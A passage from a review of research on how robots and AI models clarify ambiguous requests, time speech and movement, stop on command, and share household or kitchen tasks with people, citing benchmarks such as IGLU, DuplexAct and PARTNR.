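The guarantee holds only on average over scenes like the practice ones, so a robot could meet it by getting easy requests right and many vague ones wrong. It also counts choosing the wrong mug and spilling the stock as equal errors. A designer could set a lower ε for hot liquids, but would then need practice scenes with hot liquids. The proof also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

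### Choosing a question Ana can answer

People answer some questions more reliably than others. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, choose the question by its information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty. For a set of candidates *C* and an attribute *a* such as colour,

IG(*a*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *a*),

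where *H*(*C*) is the uncertainty before the question and *H*(*C* | *a*) is the average uncertainty left after the answer. Suppose Ana asks for "a mug" and the shelf holds two blue mugs, a white one and a red one. Four equally likely candidates make 2 bits of uncertainty. If the robot asks about colour, half the time she says "blue" and leaves 1 bit, and otherwise she leaves none. The average left over is 0.5, so the question gains 1.5 bits. If two mugs are large and two small, asking about size gains only 1 bit.

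When attributes tie, the robot picks the one people find easiest to recall. Terashima and colleagues had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it, and rank the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Colour ranked first for cups and printed text for drinks, while size and material ranked low for nearly everything.

They then tested the first question that each of three methods produced, using pictures of 120 scenes and answers from online workers. Their method led to the right object 88.5% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 79.4% when it could ask any question, and 73.7% when it had to choose one attribute itself. People also rated their method's questions as the easiest to answer.

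It is hard to tell which part of the method helped. For a shelf of books, the full method and the model limited to one attribute both asked about colour, but only the full method listed the options ("the red, orange or white one"). The test had no version that used information gain without the ranking, so it can't show what the ranking added. Nobody tested asking a second question or using a physical robot.

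The method's six attributes are colour, size, shape, text, material and illustration. If Ana's two blue mugs match on all six, every question about these attributes gains zero bits. The useful question is about place, and a good one would also tell Ana something she doesn't know: "The one by the kettle, or the one behind the box?"

"Tidy the desk" is harder, because the robot has no short list of candidates. In *CLARA*, Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they understand such commands. Their system asks where things should go, then makes a picture of the finished scene for the person to approve. Six people rated, on a five-point scale, how well the pictures matched what they had wanted. The system scored 2.90, and Gemini 2.0, which made its picture straight from the command, scored 1.40.

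Bekris and colleagues did the work in early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's models, and they didn't tell Gemini that it could ask questions. But a picture is a sensible way to confirm a plan before the robot throws anything away.

### Do machines know when to ask?

The IGLU competitions of 2021 and 2022, which used the Minecraft roles of Architect and Builder, had separate tests for when to ask and what to ask. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes the data. One online worker spent a minute building something and wrote instructions for it. Another either tried to follow them or marked them as unclear and wrote a question. Workers marked 1,056 of 8,136 instructions, about 13%, as unclear. Their questions were mostly about colour, direction, the number of blocks, or which blocks to change.

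The top three teams averaged an F1 of 0.76 on deciding when to ask, where F1 is the mean of the scores for clear and unclear instructions. A program that never asked would have scored about 0.47. To test what to ask, the organisers had programs rank a pool of questions that people had written. A program earned 1 for ranking the right question first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The top three teams averaged 0.58.

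People would not have scored perfectly either. When three annotators reviewed 100 of the instructions, their agreement on which were unclear was only "fair" on a standard scale, so some of a program's apparent mistakes may be differences of opinion. The single-turn data also end with the question, so they can't show whether an answer would have helped the Builder.

Outside such contests, language models have tended to guess. According to *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), GPT-3.5 asked 64.3% fewer follow-up questions than people when continuing the same conversations, and on one dataset it made 84.8% fewer clarifications.

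In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled turns from two sets of real chatbot logs, WildChat and Bing Chat, and from MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which a hidden person plays the assistant. In the chatbot logs, 6% of users' turns and 2% of the models' turns were clarifications. Shaikh and colleagues present this as a gap between people and models, but part of it may come from the assistant's role, since the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns.

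The users' corrections are stronger evidence that the models should have asked more. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the models and 3% of their turns with human assistants. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. These comparisons are rough because the tasks in the datasets differ. A user's turn had a 12% chance of dealing with a misunderstanding overall, but a 30% chance if the turn before had also dealt with one.

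Newer training has not clearly fixed this. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AMBISTEER*, tested three open vision-language models of about 8 billion parameters on questions such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. By default, the models almost never asked which one was meant. One of them, Qwen3-VL, asked in 44% of such cases when prompted to, and in 92% when the researchers also steered it by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity to make it more likely to ask.

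Prompting and steering together also made the models cautious about many clear questions. Across two datasets, one where the cautious response was to ask and one where it was to answer for each possible person, the models responded cautiously to 86% of ambiguous questions and 66% of clear ones. Riedler and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict whether a question was ambiguous, and used its prediction to steer the models towards or away from caution. The rate of cautious responses fell to 74% for ambiguous questions and 17% for clear ones, and the share of questions handled appropriately rose from 59% to 77%.

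Half of those test questions were ambiguous, probably a far larger share than in a kitchen. If 13 of every 100 requests were unclear, as in the IGLU data, a robot that asked about 74% of the unclear requests and 17% of the clear ones would ask roughly 10 useful questions and 15 needless ones. On the dataset about asking, the classifier caused most of the remaining errors, so better judgement about when to ask would help more than a stronger push to ask.

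Other researchers have trained models specifically to ask about ambiguous pictures, so training can change the habit on a narrow task. Riedler and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models. Those models may still fail to notice when they need to ask, since even GPT-5.6 often failed to list every object a request could refer to.

### What a question costs the person

The mug scene used an invented penalty for asking a question. Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring that penalty, in the study of 32 people mentioned earlier. Each person worked across a table from Tiago, a robot with an arm. Tiago either asked before acting, for example by checking where a test tube should go, or acted without asking. It also either understood requests correctly or misread them in plausible ways, for example by taking "Can you…?" as a question about its abilities. Eight people were assigned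 to each of the four combinations.

Each participant did a low-stakes task, stocking a pretend grocery shelf, and a high-stakes task, preparing a pretend injection for a critically ill patient beside a timer counting down from ten minutes. A second robot, Diego, made scripted indirect requests to Tiago so that every participant saw Tiago respond to some. After each response to Diego, participants rated their sense of mutual understanding with Tiago, so these ratings partly reflect exchanges they only watched. At the end of each task, they rated how much effort they and Tiago had put into communicating.

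| | Sense of mutual understanding | Person's own effort | Effort people saw in the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot asked first | No clear difference (*p* = 0.096) | Higher (*p* < 0.001) | No clear difference (*p* = 0.94) |
| Robot misunderstood | Lower (*p* < 0.001) | Higher (*p* = 0.016) | No clear difference (*p* = 0.117) |
| High stakes | No clear difference (*p* = 0.604) | Slightly higher (*p* < 0.001) | No clear difference (*p* = 0.057) |
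| Extra effect of asking and misunderstanding together | No clear difference (*p* = 0.242) | No clear difference (*p* = 0.061) | Higher (*p* = 0.021) |

The clearest result is that understanding people correctly mattered far more than asking. Ratings of mutual understanding clustered at the two ends of the scale, high when Tiago understood correctly and low when it didn't.

The figures for people's own effort need more caution. Four of the seven estimates in that analysis, including those for asking and for high stakes, have a standard error of 0.002, while the other three have standard errors between 0.8 and 1.9. An error of 0.002 is implausibly small for 32 people and probably means the software failed to fit the model properly. The finding that misunderstandings took more effort doesn't have this problem. The estimate for asking and misunderstanding together suggests that questions added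 less effort, or even saved some, when Tiago had the request wrong. The decision rule would predict this, but the result could be due to chance.

In the interviews, people in the grocery task described getting impatient when Tiago asked about things it had already understood. One "just wanted to press a skip button", and another began giving very precise instructions to avoid the questions. Of the people whose robot acted on misunderstandings without asking, one became "a bit resentful". Another, in the medical task, asked Tiago whether it knew where the 30 grams of powder was before asking it to fetch anything.

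In the medical task, people generally welcomed questions, even from a robot that had understood them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that partners should put in effort according to how serious a mistake would be, instead of always minimizing effort. They recommend that a robot ask when it is unsure and the stakes are high, and act without asking when it is confident and the stakes are low. An occasional wrong action is acceptable in a low-stakes task if the person can interrupt it. In a high-stakes task, the robot should confirm even when it is confident.

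They present this "balanced communication effort" as an extension of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's principle of least collaborative effort. It is arguably closer to the grounding criterion, which is stricter for an injection than for a grocery shelf. The decision rule leads to the same choices. Nobody can be sure that Tiago has understood until it acts, so a confirmation may be worth asking for even if it proves unnecessary.

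The evidence comes mostly from interviews, and some people were commenting on versions of the robot they had not used. Six participants said the stakes didn't affect how they felt because they knew it was a simulation. The study was also short, and Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that, over a longer collaboration, a robot can move from asking, to talking while it acts, to acting silently. For Ana, the penalty for asking a question may rise from 1 in the first week to 3 by the second month.

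### When the request rests on a mistake

Sometimes none of the robot's guesses can be right. If Ana asks for the green mug and there isn't one, the robot should tell her so. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight of these models in simulation on instructions that contradicted themselves, named missing objects, described positions wrongly or asked for something physically impossible. They compared each attempt with the same model's attempt at a valid version of the task.

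The false instructions lowered the rate at which models completed the original task by between 17 and 56 percentage points, though one model, π0.5, still completed it 77% of the time. When the robots failed, they had often still attempted the task rather than refused it, which Hou and colleagues call "failed persistence". In cases where a model succeeded on the valid task and failed on the false one, the arm still covered on average 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the object, depending on the model, and its movements were only 13% to 37% weaker. In a kitchen, a robot that did this could knock over a mug while failing to pick it up.

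A prompt telling the models to check the instruction first didn't reliably help. No model improved on all four measures of its movements. For two models, the prompt mainly hurt performance, cutting success on valid tasks by 20 and 39 points.

Carrying on is not always wrong, though, since people sometimes describe things poorly and rely on their partner to work out what they mean. If Ana says "the mug on the left" and the only mug is on the right, most people would pass it to her. Hou and colleagues count this as continuing despite a false premise.

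The tested models also had no way to speak, so they could show doubt only by moving differently. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hsieh and colleagues, who trained a vision-language-action model to spot a false premise and reply with a question or correction before moving. A robot trained that way could tell Ana there is no green mug and offer her a blue one.

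## Timing speech and movement

Once a robot has decided whether to ask, speak or act, it still has to do so promptly. If it says "The blue one by the kettle?" three seconds after Ana stops talking, she may already have repeated herself or picked up the mug.

### The time budget

People typically leave about 200 milliseconds between turns, according to Levinson and Torreira (2015) in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*. *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages that found an average gap of 59 milliseconds. Preparing to speak takes much longer. *Breathing for answering* reports that people need 600 to 1,200 milliseconds to start naming a picture and about 1,500 to start a simple sentence describing one. Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners must predict when a turn will end and plan their reply while the other person is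 still talking. *Timing in Conversation* estimates that a turn must last at least 800 milliseconds for the reply to follow within 200.

Many talking robots instead run their stages one after another. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (Skantze and Irfan, 2025) reports the delays for such a system on Furhat, a robot head with an animated face. Furhat has no arms, so the last row of the table uses a figure from *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), in which the robot chooses its next step once a second.

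| Stage | Delay | Time since Ana stopped talking |
|---|---|---|
| The speech recogniser waits for silence | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| A language model writes the reply | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Speech synthesis turns it into sound | 1.0 s | 2.5 s (the robot speaks) |
| The arm waits for its next planning step | Up to 1.0 s | Up to 3.5 s (the arm moves) |

The speech figures are realistic, since Furhat's delays clustered around 2.6 seconds in use. The last row shows how long a command might wait if it just missed a planning step. Hi Robot avoids that wait by replanning as soon as a person speaks. An engineer could also send the text to the arm while the speech is still being synthesised, so that the arm would start moving within 2.5 seconds. Even then, the robot would take about twelve times as long as a person to respond.

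In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had participants in virtual reality talk to characters that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made the characters seem worse, especially beyond 4 seconds. Characters seemed to respond faster when they said something like "Hmm, let's see" and touched their chin, but a loading icon with a sound made no significant difference. The paper also cites evidence that people can take a wait of about five seconds as a "no".

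### Waiting for silence

The simplest way for the robot to tell that Ana has finished speaking is to wait until she has been silent for a set time. Suppose she says "Put the onions in the…", looks round for a clean bowl, and adds "blue one". With a one-second threshold, the robot interrupts if she pauses for longer than a second. A two-second threshold would make this interruption less likely but add a second to every reply.

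Silence also doesn't help while the robot is talking. If Ana speaks then, she may be objecting or only saying "mm-hm", and a robot that can't tell which may stop for no reason. Many systems therefore ignore whatever people say while the system is speaking.

### Predicting the end of a turn

Skantze and Irfan replaced the silence rule with two models that predict turn-taking. One of them, TurnGPT, is a small text-based language model trained on 385,000 written conversations with a marker at the end of every turn. The probability it gives to that marker estimates how likely it is that the speaker has finished. That probability is low after "I would like to order a". After "I would like to order a burger", the speaker may be finished or may be about to add to the order, and the words alone don't show which.

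Voice Activity Projection (VAP) uses the last 30 seconds of audio from both speakers to predict, about ten times a second, who will be talking over the next two seconds. It was trained on about 1,000 hours of American telephone calls without hand-labelled turns. Skantze and Irfan reduce its output to two predictions, one for the next 0.6 seconds and one for the 1.4 seconds after that.

The robot may speak once both predictions have pointed to the end of Ana's turn for half a second. If VAP misses the end, the robot waits up to three seconds, depending on TurnGPT's estimate. Meanwhile, the system drafts replies to what she has said so far and drops a draft if she adds something that changes the meaning, so a reply is sometimes ready as soon as the robot may speak.

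The same predictions help when Ana talks over the robot. If VAP predicts that she will be talking both now and a moment later, the robot stops at the next word. If it predicts that she will talk now but the robot will be talking a moment later, she is probably just saying "yeah", and the robot carries on. After a real interruption, the system records only the words the robot spoke. Otherwise the robot would treat the rest of the sentence as common ground, although Ana never heard it.

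To test the system, 39 adults talked to Furhat about ethical dilemmas, spending seven minutes with each version. The older version waited for silence and showed a red light when it wasn't listening. Afterwards, participants played back the recordings and marked where the robot had not let them speak.

| | Waiting for silence | Predicting turns |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay | 2.7 s | 1.5 s |
| Most common delay | 2.6 s | 0.6 s |
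| Robot turns that interrupted the person | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Participants who preferred it | 9 | 27 |

Three participants had no preference. Shorter delays usually lead to more interruptions, so reducing both is good evidence that the predictions work. But participants didn't rate the older version as significantly slower to respond, perhaps because the robot led the conversation and a pause before its next question seemed natural.

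The preference is harder to interpret. A video had warned participants that the older version might interrupt them if they paused. Unlike the new version, the older one also didn't prepare replies early or let participants interrupt it. The study can't show how much each of these differences contributed. Participants also wore headsets, which a cook would not. Some who preferred the older version said the red light helped them pace the conversation.

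### Speaking before the answer is ready

Predicting the end of a turn doesn't help if the robot has nothing ready to say. In *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation* (Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira, 2026), the robot begins with a short preface while a larger model writes the main answer. A small classifier checks the visitor's words as they arrive and signals when the request is predictable. If a visitor says "McDonald's would be nice", the robot can prepare "The burger shop…" before the sentence ends. VAP determines when the robot says it. To limit the damage from a wrong guess, the preface can have at most ten Japanese characters and can't state new facts.

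The robot gave directions to visitors in a Japanese shopping mall for three weekdays. It switched at random times between no preface, a fixed filler such as "I see", and a preface based on the request.

| | First sound | Silence before the main answer | Total silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preface | 2.45 s | None | 2.45 s |
| Fixed filler | 0.94 s | 0.74 s | 1.68 s |
| Preface based on the request | 1.15 s | 0.43 s | 1.58 s |

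The last column is the sum of the two averages. The tailored preface started later than the filler but left a shorter gap before the answer, so the total silence was nearly the same for both. Visitors waited longer than these figures show, because the logs leave out the delay before the recognised text appeared.

Of the 251 tailored prefaces, 20 went wrong. Half of those were cut off, and most of the others were vague. For example, when someone asked where the clothes shop UNIQLO was, the robot replied, "Are you looking for something?" Ratings didn't differ significantly between the three versions, but with only 30 questionnaires for each, the study could have missed a modest effect. A designer has little reason, based on these results, to choose the tailored preface over "I see".

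### Full-duplex models

The systems described so far pass a conversation between separate programs. A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time, and it decides when to do each. *DuplexSLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides time into steps of 160 milliseconds. In each step, the model takes in 160 milliseconds of the user's voice, produces the same length of its own speech or silence, and writes up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words) on a separate action channel. The number of tokens is small because the model has to finish all the computing for a step before the next one starts.

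The action channel carries brief plans, commands to other software, and labels such as "interrupt" and "backchannel" (short feedback like "mm-hm"). If someone asks for a Beatles song while the model is talking about something else, the model can start the music and keep talking. Longer commands continue over several steps. The model's actions are things like changing the air conditioning in a car, and it doesn't move a robot.

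In the researchers' own tests, the model stopped speaking in 99% of cases when interrupted, after an average of 0.40 seconds. It issued commands 0.64 seconds after the relevant words, compared with 2.77 seconds for a speech recogniser followed by a language model. The faster model was less accurate, getting 86% of commands right against 91% for the slower system, and 75% against 89% on requests with several commands. The researchers tested behaviours they had trained the model on, so it may do less well on others.

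### When movement takes a turn

A reach can serve as a turn in the conversation, as when the Lego builders held a block over a spot and the director answered "yes". When the robot's arm starts towards the blue mugs, Ana learns that it heard her and roughly what it understood, and she can object before it picks one up. Movement can therefore serve as a preface, and it may come sooner than speech because the robot doesn't have to synthesise a voice.

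An early reach is safe only while the robot can still change its plan. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, call the point where a provisional interpretation starts to have consequences the "commitment boundary". They stress that this point need not come when the person stops speaking. While Ana is saying "pass me the other…", the robot can move its arm towards the counter. It should wait for the whole request before it grasps a mug, and longer still before it empties one.

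Gestures also have to fit the words they accompany. The model in *Full-Duplex Interaction with Speech, Expressions and Gestures* (2026) learns to produce speech, gestures and facial expressions together, while some earlier systems added gestures to a finished speech model. *Embodied Interaction Policy* (2026) does something similar on a humanoid robot. The system started responding sooner than one built from separate parts, and handled interruptions about equally well. The robot's movements express emotion or show that it is listening, which is easier than timing a reach around a person's hands.

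### A slow model directing a fast controller

A large model that can work out what Ana wants is usually too slow to steer an arm. Hi Robot splits the work between two vision-language models. The slow one uses the camera images and the person's request to write a simple command, such as "pick up one slice of bread". The fast one, a vision-language-action model, turns the command and the latest images into short sequences of movements. The slow model writes a new command every second, or immediately when the person speaks.

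Suppose the robot clearing a table picks up a bowl to throw away, and the person says, "That's not trash." The system transcribes the remark and gives it to the slow model with the current images, which show what "that" refers to. The slow model then writes a command to put the bowl down. It can also add a reply, which the system speaks aloud and removes before passing the command on.

Recordings of robots rarely include remarks like this, so Shi and colleagues created synthetic ones. They split recordings of people operating the robots into short skills, then prompted a large model to generate what someone might have said just before each skill.

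The Hi Robot paper compares its system with others on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. A rater who didn't know which method was running judged whether the commands fitted the request. Hi Robot scored over 40% higher on average than a version with GPT-4o as the slow model, which sometimes issued nonsense such as "pick up bermuda triangle". GPT-4o had no training on the robot's data and is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would do in its place.

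Even when a single model had trained on the same invented remarks, it often went back to clearing everything off the table. When an expert typed the commands instead, the fast controller made almost no mistakes, so most mistakes came from choosing the wrong step. The researchers didn't report how quickly the arm responded to a correction. After a remark such as "leave it alone", the person has to tell the robot when it may return to the earlier task, so the robot doesn't revise its whole plan by itself.

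### Stopping the arm

If Ana shouts "stop" because the robot is about to knock over a pan, it has to stop moving as well as talking. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that can stop both. It runs two copies of the same model, one doing the current job and the other listening. If Ana asks a question while the robot is working, the second copy answers while the arm keeps working. If she says "stop", the second copy produces a halt marker that ends the first copy's stream of movements and sends a stop command to the robot.

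If Ana gives the robot a different job, the second copy takes over, and the arm first retraces its recorded movements back to its starting position. This is sensible on an empty table, but in a kitchen Ana may have put her hand or a hot pan where the arm has just been.

Liu and colleagues criticise earlier systems, including Hi Robot, for having to finish the current step before acting on a new instruction. That seems too harsh on Hi Robot, which writes a new command as soon as the person speaks, although its fast controller may still have a short run of movement to complete. Their own system, VITA-E, stopped very reliably in tests on a physical humanoid. They trained it to stop by inserting remarks like "Stop!" at random points in recordings of robot movements, but a person in a hurry might instead say "careful!" or just gasp.

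*End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) uses one model for all four tasks. When someone tells it to stop during a movement, the model says "Action Cancelled" and stops the arm. It can usually tell such a command from an ordinary question. The model works in one-second steps, which the paper suggests makes the timing easier to learn. But long steps are poorly suited to emergencies. At an assumed speed of half a metre per second, an arm travels 8 centimetres in a 160-millisecond step and 50 centimetres in a one-second step.

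### Which behaviours still fail

Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexAct*, tested 14 full-duplex speech models on eight conversational actions in 24 kinds of situation. Just over half of the 4,691 test cases came from recordings of real conversations, and the researchers generated the rest. They first checked whether the model did the right thing at the right moment. If it had, they checked whether what followed made sense. For example, a model that waits through a pause should then take account of what the person added. The table gives the range for the four commercial models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba.

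| What the model should do | Did it at the right moment | Then followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Wait while the person pauses | 89.3–99.8% | 74.3–95.7% |
| Ignore speech that isn't relevant | 68.5–98.5% | 73.8–81.3% |
| Start its turn on time | 27.5–41.3% | 78.6–83.0% |
| Give brief feedback such as "mm-hm" | 0.2–3.8% | Too few cases |
| Stop when interrupted | 100% | 96.7–100% |
| Keep talking when it should | 57.2–72.5% | 39.3–57.3% |
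| Interrupt when it should | 0–8.8% | Too few cases |
| Resume after an interruption | 77.7–97.0% | 78.6–90.3% |

All four models stopped talking every time, but took 1.6 to 2.4 seconds to do so, which would be far too slow for a robot arm. Interrupting was among the weakest skills, and a kitchen robot needs it if Ana is chatting while a cloth catches fire. Moshi, an open model, interrupted at the right moment in 67.5% of cases but never said anything useful when it did.

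The models also struggled to adjust what they were saying. When the person's remark called for a shorter or simpler answer, the models usually kept talking, as they should, but they changed only about 5% of those answers overall. Training on a specific behaviour does help. Raon-SpeechChat, which was specially trained to give brief feedback, did so correctly in 31% of cases, by far the highest score. Such feedback matters less for a robot that can nod, but none of these tests involved a body.

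*PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a robot's situation. Its 1,507 sessions, which were played to five commercial services, use video and sound from scenes such as shops and reception desks, some of them recorded by robots. The table shows how the services handled conversation, with Qwen Omni and GPT Realtime using silence to detect turns.

| Service | Requests answered aloud in time | Responses to speech that wasn't a request | Spoke during the person's pause | Median delay to first sound |
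|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Omni | 72.3% | 70.6% | 8.2% | 1.32 s |
| MOSS | 57.0% | 29.9% | 15.1% | 1.54 s |
| Doubao | 56.7% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 1.39 s |
| Gemini Live | 41.2% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 1.03 s |
| GPT Realtime | 27.8% | 71.8% | 0.0% | 3.83 s |

GPT Realtime's perfect score on pauses probably reflects its long delay, since most pauses would end before it made a sound. With a different turn-detection setting, its median delay rose to 4.20 seconds. Some responses in the third column may be harmless acknowledgements, but a service that starts to answer 70% of remarks that aren't requests would be tiring in a busy kitchen. These services often lack the separate skill of working out who is being addressed.

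They were also poor at judging when to speak without being asked. In scenes with a hazard, such as a child climbing a shelf behind a carer's back, they spoke up in 17% to 49% of cases. In ordinary scenes where they should have stayed quiet, they spoke in 22% to 66%. Four of the five spoke more often in the ordinary scenes than in the dangerous ones.

Good timing also didn't guarantee that a service used what customers said. When asked to summarise customers' final orders after changes and cancellations, the services averaged 1.5 to 1.9 out of 3. A robot could likewise stop talking as soon as Ana corrects it and still add the wrong ingredient to the soup.

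The researchers played back recordings, so most of these scenes couldn't change in response to what a service did. They also counted an interruption as handled when the service sent a cancellation signal, but that signal doesn't show when the sound stopped. Feng and colleagues plan to measure on physical robots how quickly speech and movement each stop, and whether one can continue when a person interrupts the other.

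## Dividing the work with a person

Ana and the robot have half an hour to get lentil soup on the table for six. Somebody has to stir, cut bread, carry bowls and find the salt, and Ana hasn't said who does what. Even a robot that answers her promptly won't help much if it goes to fetch the bowls she is already carrying, or waits for orders while she does everything.

### What makes work joint

In 1991 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque compared driving in a convoy with driving in ordinary traffic. In both cases the cars may take the same road and avoid one another, but only the drivers in the convoy act together, because they are committed to a shared goal. In their account, each partner keeps the goal until they all believe, and know that the others believe, that they have reached it, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it has gone. So a driver who learns privately that the road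 ahead is closed has to make sure the others know, rather than just turning off.

In 1990, Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner focused on the partners' plan, using the example of two children building a tower together, each with blocks of a different colour. The children have a "SharedPlan", meaning that they agree on the steps, each intends to do some of them, and each counts on the other's intentions. This differs from each child planning a tower with gaps that the other happens to fill. Grosz and Sarit Kraus later extended the idea to plans that partners fill in as they go, and added that each partner intends the other's part to succeed.

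| Part of the theory | What the robot must do | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | Check that Ana wants the same result | "Soup and bread for six?" |
| Commitment | Go back to the job after an interruption or a failed attempt | Pick up the spoon it dropped |
| Duty to tell | Report when the goal is met, hopeless or no longer needed | "There's no bread left" |
| Agreed steps | Track who is doing each step and what has to come first | Bowls on the table before the soup goes in |
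| Wanting the partner to succeed | Keep out of her way, and help if she is stuck | Step back from the drawer she needs |

These theories specify what partners must believe, but not how a program could find out whether they believe it. They also don't specify which partner should do which part of a task, such as cutting the bread.

### Reading a goal from movement

Ana often shows what she is going to do next by starting to do it. Inverse planning is a way for the robot to use this. A planner starts from a goal and works out sensible actions. Inverse planning runs the other way, from the actions to the goal that would make them sensible. If *g* is a possible goal, *s* the current situation and *a* the action the robot has just seen, then

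P(*g* | *a*, *s*) ∝ P(*a* | *g*, *s*) P(*g*), where P(*a* | *g*, *s*) ∝ exp(−β × cost of reaching *g* by way of *a*).

The parameter β measures how reliably the person takes the shortest route. Suppose the soup pot is three steps to Ana's left and the plates are three steps to her right, and the robot thinks she is equally likely to want either. She steps left. If she wants the pot, going left takes 3 steps in total, while stepping right first would take 5. With β = 1, the chance of a left step is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 if she wants the pot and 0.12 if she wants the plates, so the robot is 88% sure that she is going for the pot. After a second step left it is 98% sure, and it can fetch the plates. If Ana wanders about while she thinks (β = 0.2), one step raises the probability to only 0.60, and the robot should wait. The method also fails if her real goal, such as getting a towel, isn't among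 those the robot considers.

A trial with five people suggests that inferring a partner's goal helps a robot work with people. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot that used a language model to infer its partner's hidden goal completed tasks in 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 for the same robot without the inference. A third version, trained by reinforcement learning on past data, did so badly that four of the five participants gave up on it in frustration. With so few participants, the difference between the two language-model versions could easily be due to chance.

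A request can also be part of a larger goal. In a game from *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), a player who asks "Can you unlock this red door?" is trying to reach a gem behind a red door and a blue one. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 often treated the request as an isolated task. With a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o recognised the player's intention about as often as people did.

Joining a job that someone else has half finished is harder. *STEP* (2026) describes a system that estimates what a worker has already assembled and then plans the rest. When the worker had done 30% of the steps, the robot could carry out 85% of the steps in the resulting plans, compared with 64% for an earlier method. But the system's error in estimating the current state nearly doubled as the worker's share rose from 30% to 90%. The tests used recorded sequences, so no worker could correct the robot. The system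 in *PACT* (2026) watches a person's first task, infers the larger intention behind it and then chooses between asking and acting. This is closer to what Ana needs, though the system's partner is simulated.

### Learning to work with strangers in Overcooked

Overcooked is a video game in which players share a cramped kitchen. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version in which two players carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it. They trained agents by self-play, in which each agent practises with copies of itself. These agents scored very well together but much worse with people.

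Two copies of an agent trained together can settle on any habit that works. If both have learned to walk clockwise round the counter, they never collide. A person who walks the other way blocks the agent, which has never had to give way because its partner always did what it expected. Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent alongside a model of human play, which they built by behavioural cloning from recorded games. That agent generally did better with people.

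Recording people is expensive, and DJ Strouse and colleagues showed in 2021 that agents can be trained to work with people without it. They trained a group of agents by self-play from different random starting points and saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training. Then they trained a new agent to work with all of the saved ones. Some of these partners were clumsy and some barely moved, so the new agent had to cope with habits and mistakes it would never have met by playing with a copy of itself. People scored higher with this agent than with self-play agents or one trained with a model of human play, and they preferred it.

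However, Overcooked has a fixed recipe and no language, so the agent learns how different partners cook but never has to find out which dish they want.

### PARTNR: chores from written instructions

Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *PARTNR*, moved the question to whole houses and written instructions. The benchmark holds 100,000 tasks for a simulated person and a simulated robot in 60 houses. The tasks come in four types, which can overlap:

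| Type | Example | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint-free | "Let's move all dirty plates to the sink." | Only the division of labour |
| Spatial | "Let's place the books on the shelf next to each other." | Where things end up |
| Temporal | Clear the candles off the dining table, and only then bring the plates | The order of steps |
| Heterogeneous | "Let's wash the dishes before putting them in shelves." | The robot can't wash, so the person must |

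A language model wrote the tasks, and a simulator rejected those that were impossible in the house. People corrected 1,000 of the tasks to serve as patterns for the rest. A small program checks the result of each task. For the books, it tests whether each one is on the shelf and whether they are side by side. A task succeeds only if every condition holds.

In the main experiments, a language model, usually Llama 3.1 70B, planned for each partner by choosing actions such as "pick" or "open".

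| Who planned | How actions and perception worked | Success | Simulator steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, working alone | Idealised | 73% | 2,519 |
| One model for both partners | Idealised | 74% | 2,298 |
| A separate model for each partner | Idealised | 73% | 3,295 |
| A separate model for each partner | Learned movements, idealised perception | 57% | 6,495 |
| A separate model for each partner | Learned movements, map built from cameras | 30% | 12,491 |

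People solved 93% of the tasks. The paper compares this with the 30% in the last row, but the two figures were measured differently. People steered their character with a keyboard and mouse, so they didn't have to rely on the learned movements or the faulty map. They also had up to three attempts at each task, with an explanation of what had gone wrong, and Chang and colleagues counted the successful one. The benchmark excludes tasks that nobody solved in six attempts. The 73% for idealised actions is a fairer comparison, though it still somewhat favours the people.

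In the trials with people, 129 participants without special expertise completed a tutorial and then did the chores in a web browser. Some worked alone, and some worked in pairs, with one person controlling the robot. Others worked with a robot controlled by a language model, either the 70B model or a smaller 8B model trained on the 70B model's successful runs. Participants with a partner saw the partner's view in a corner of the screen.

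| Team | Steps, validation tasks | Steps, test tasks | Robot's share of the subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 3,047 | 3,938 | None |
| Two people | 2,370 | 2,668 | 59–60% |
| Person and 70B model | 4,268 | 4,080 | 12–16% |
| Person and fine-tuned 8B model | 3,443 | 3,403 | 26% |

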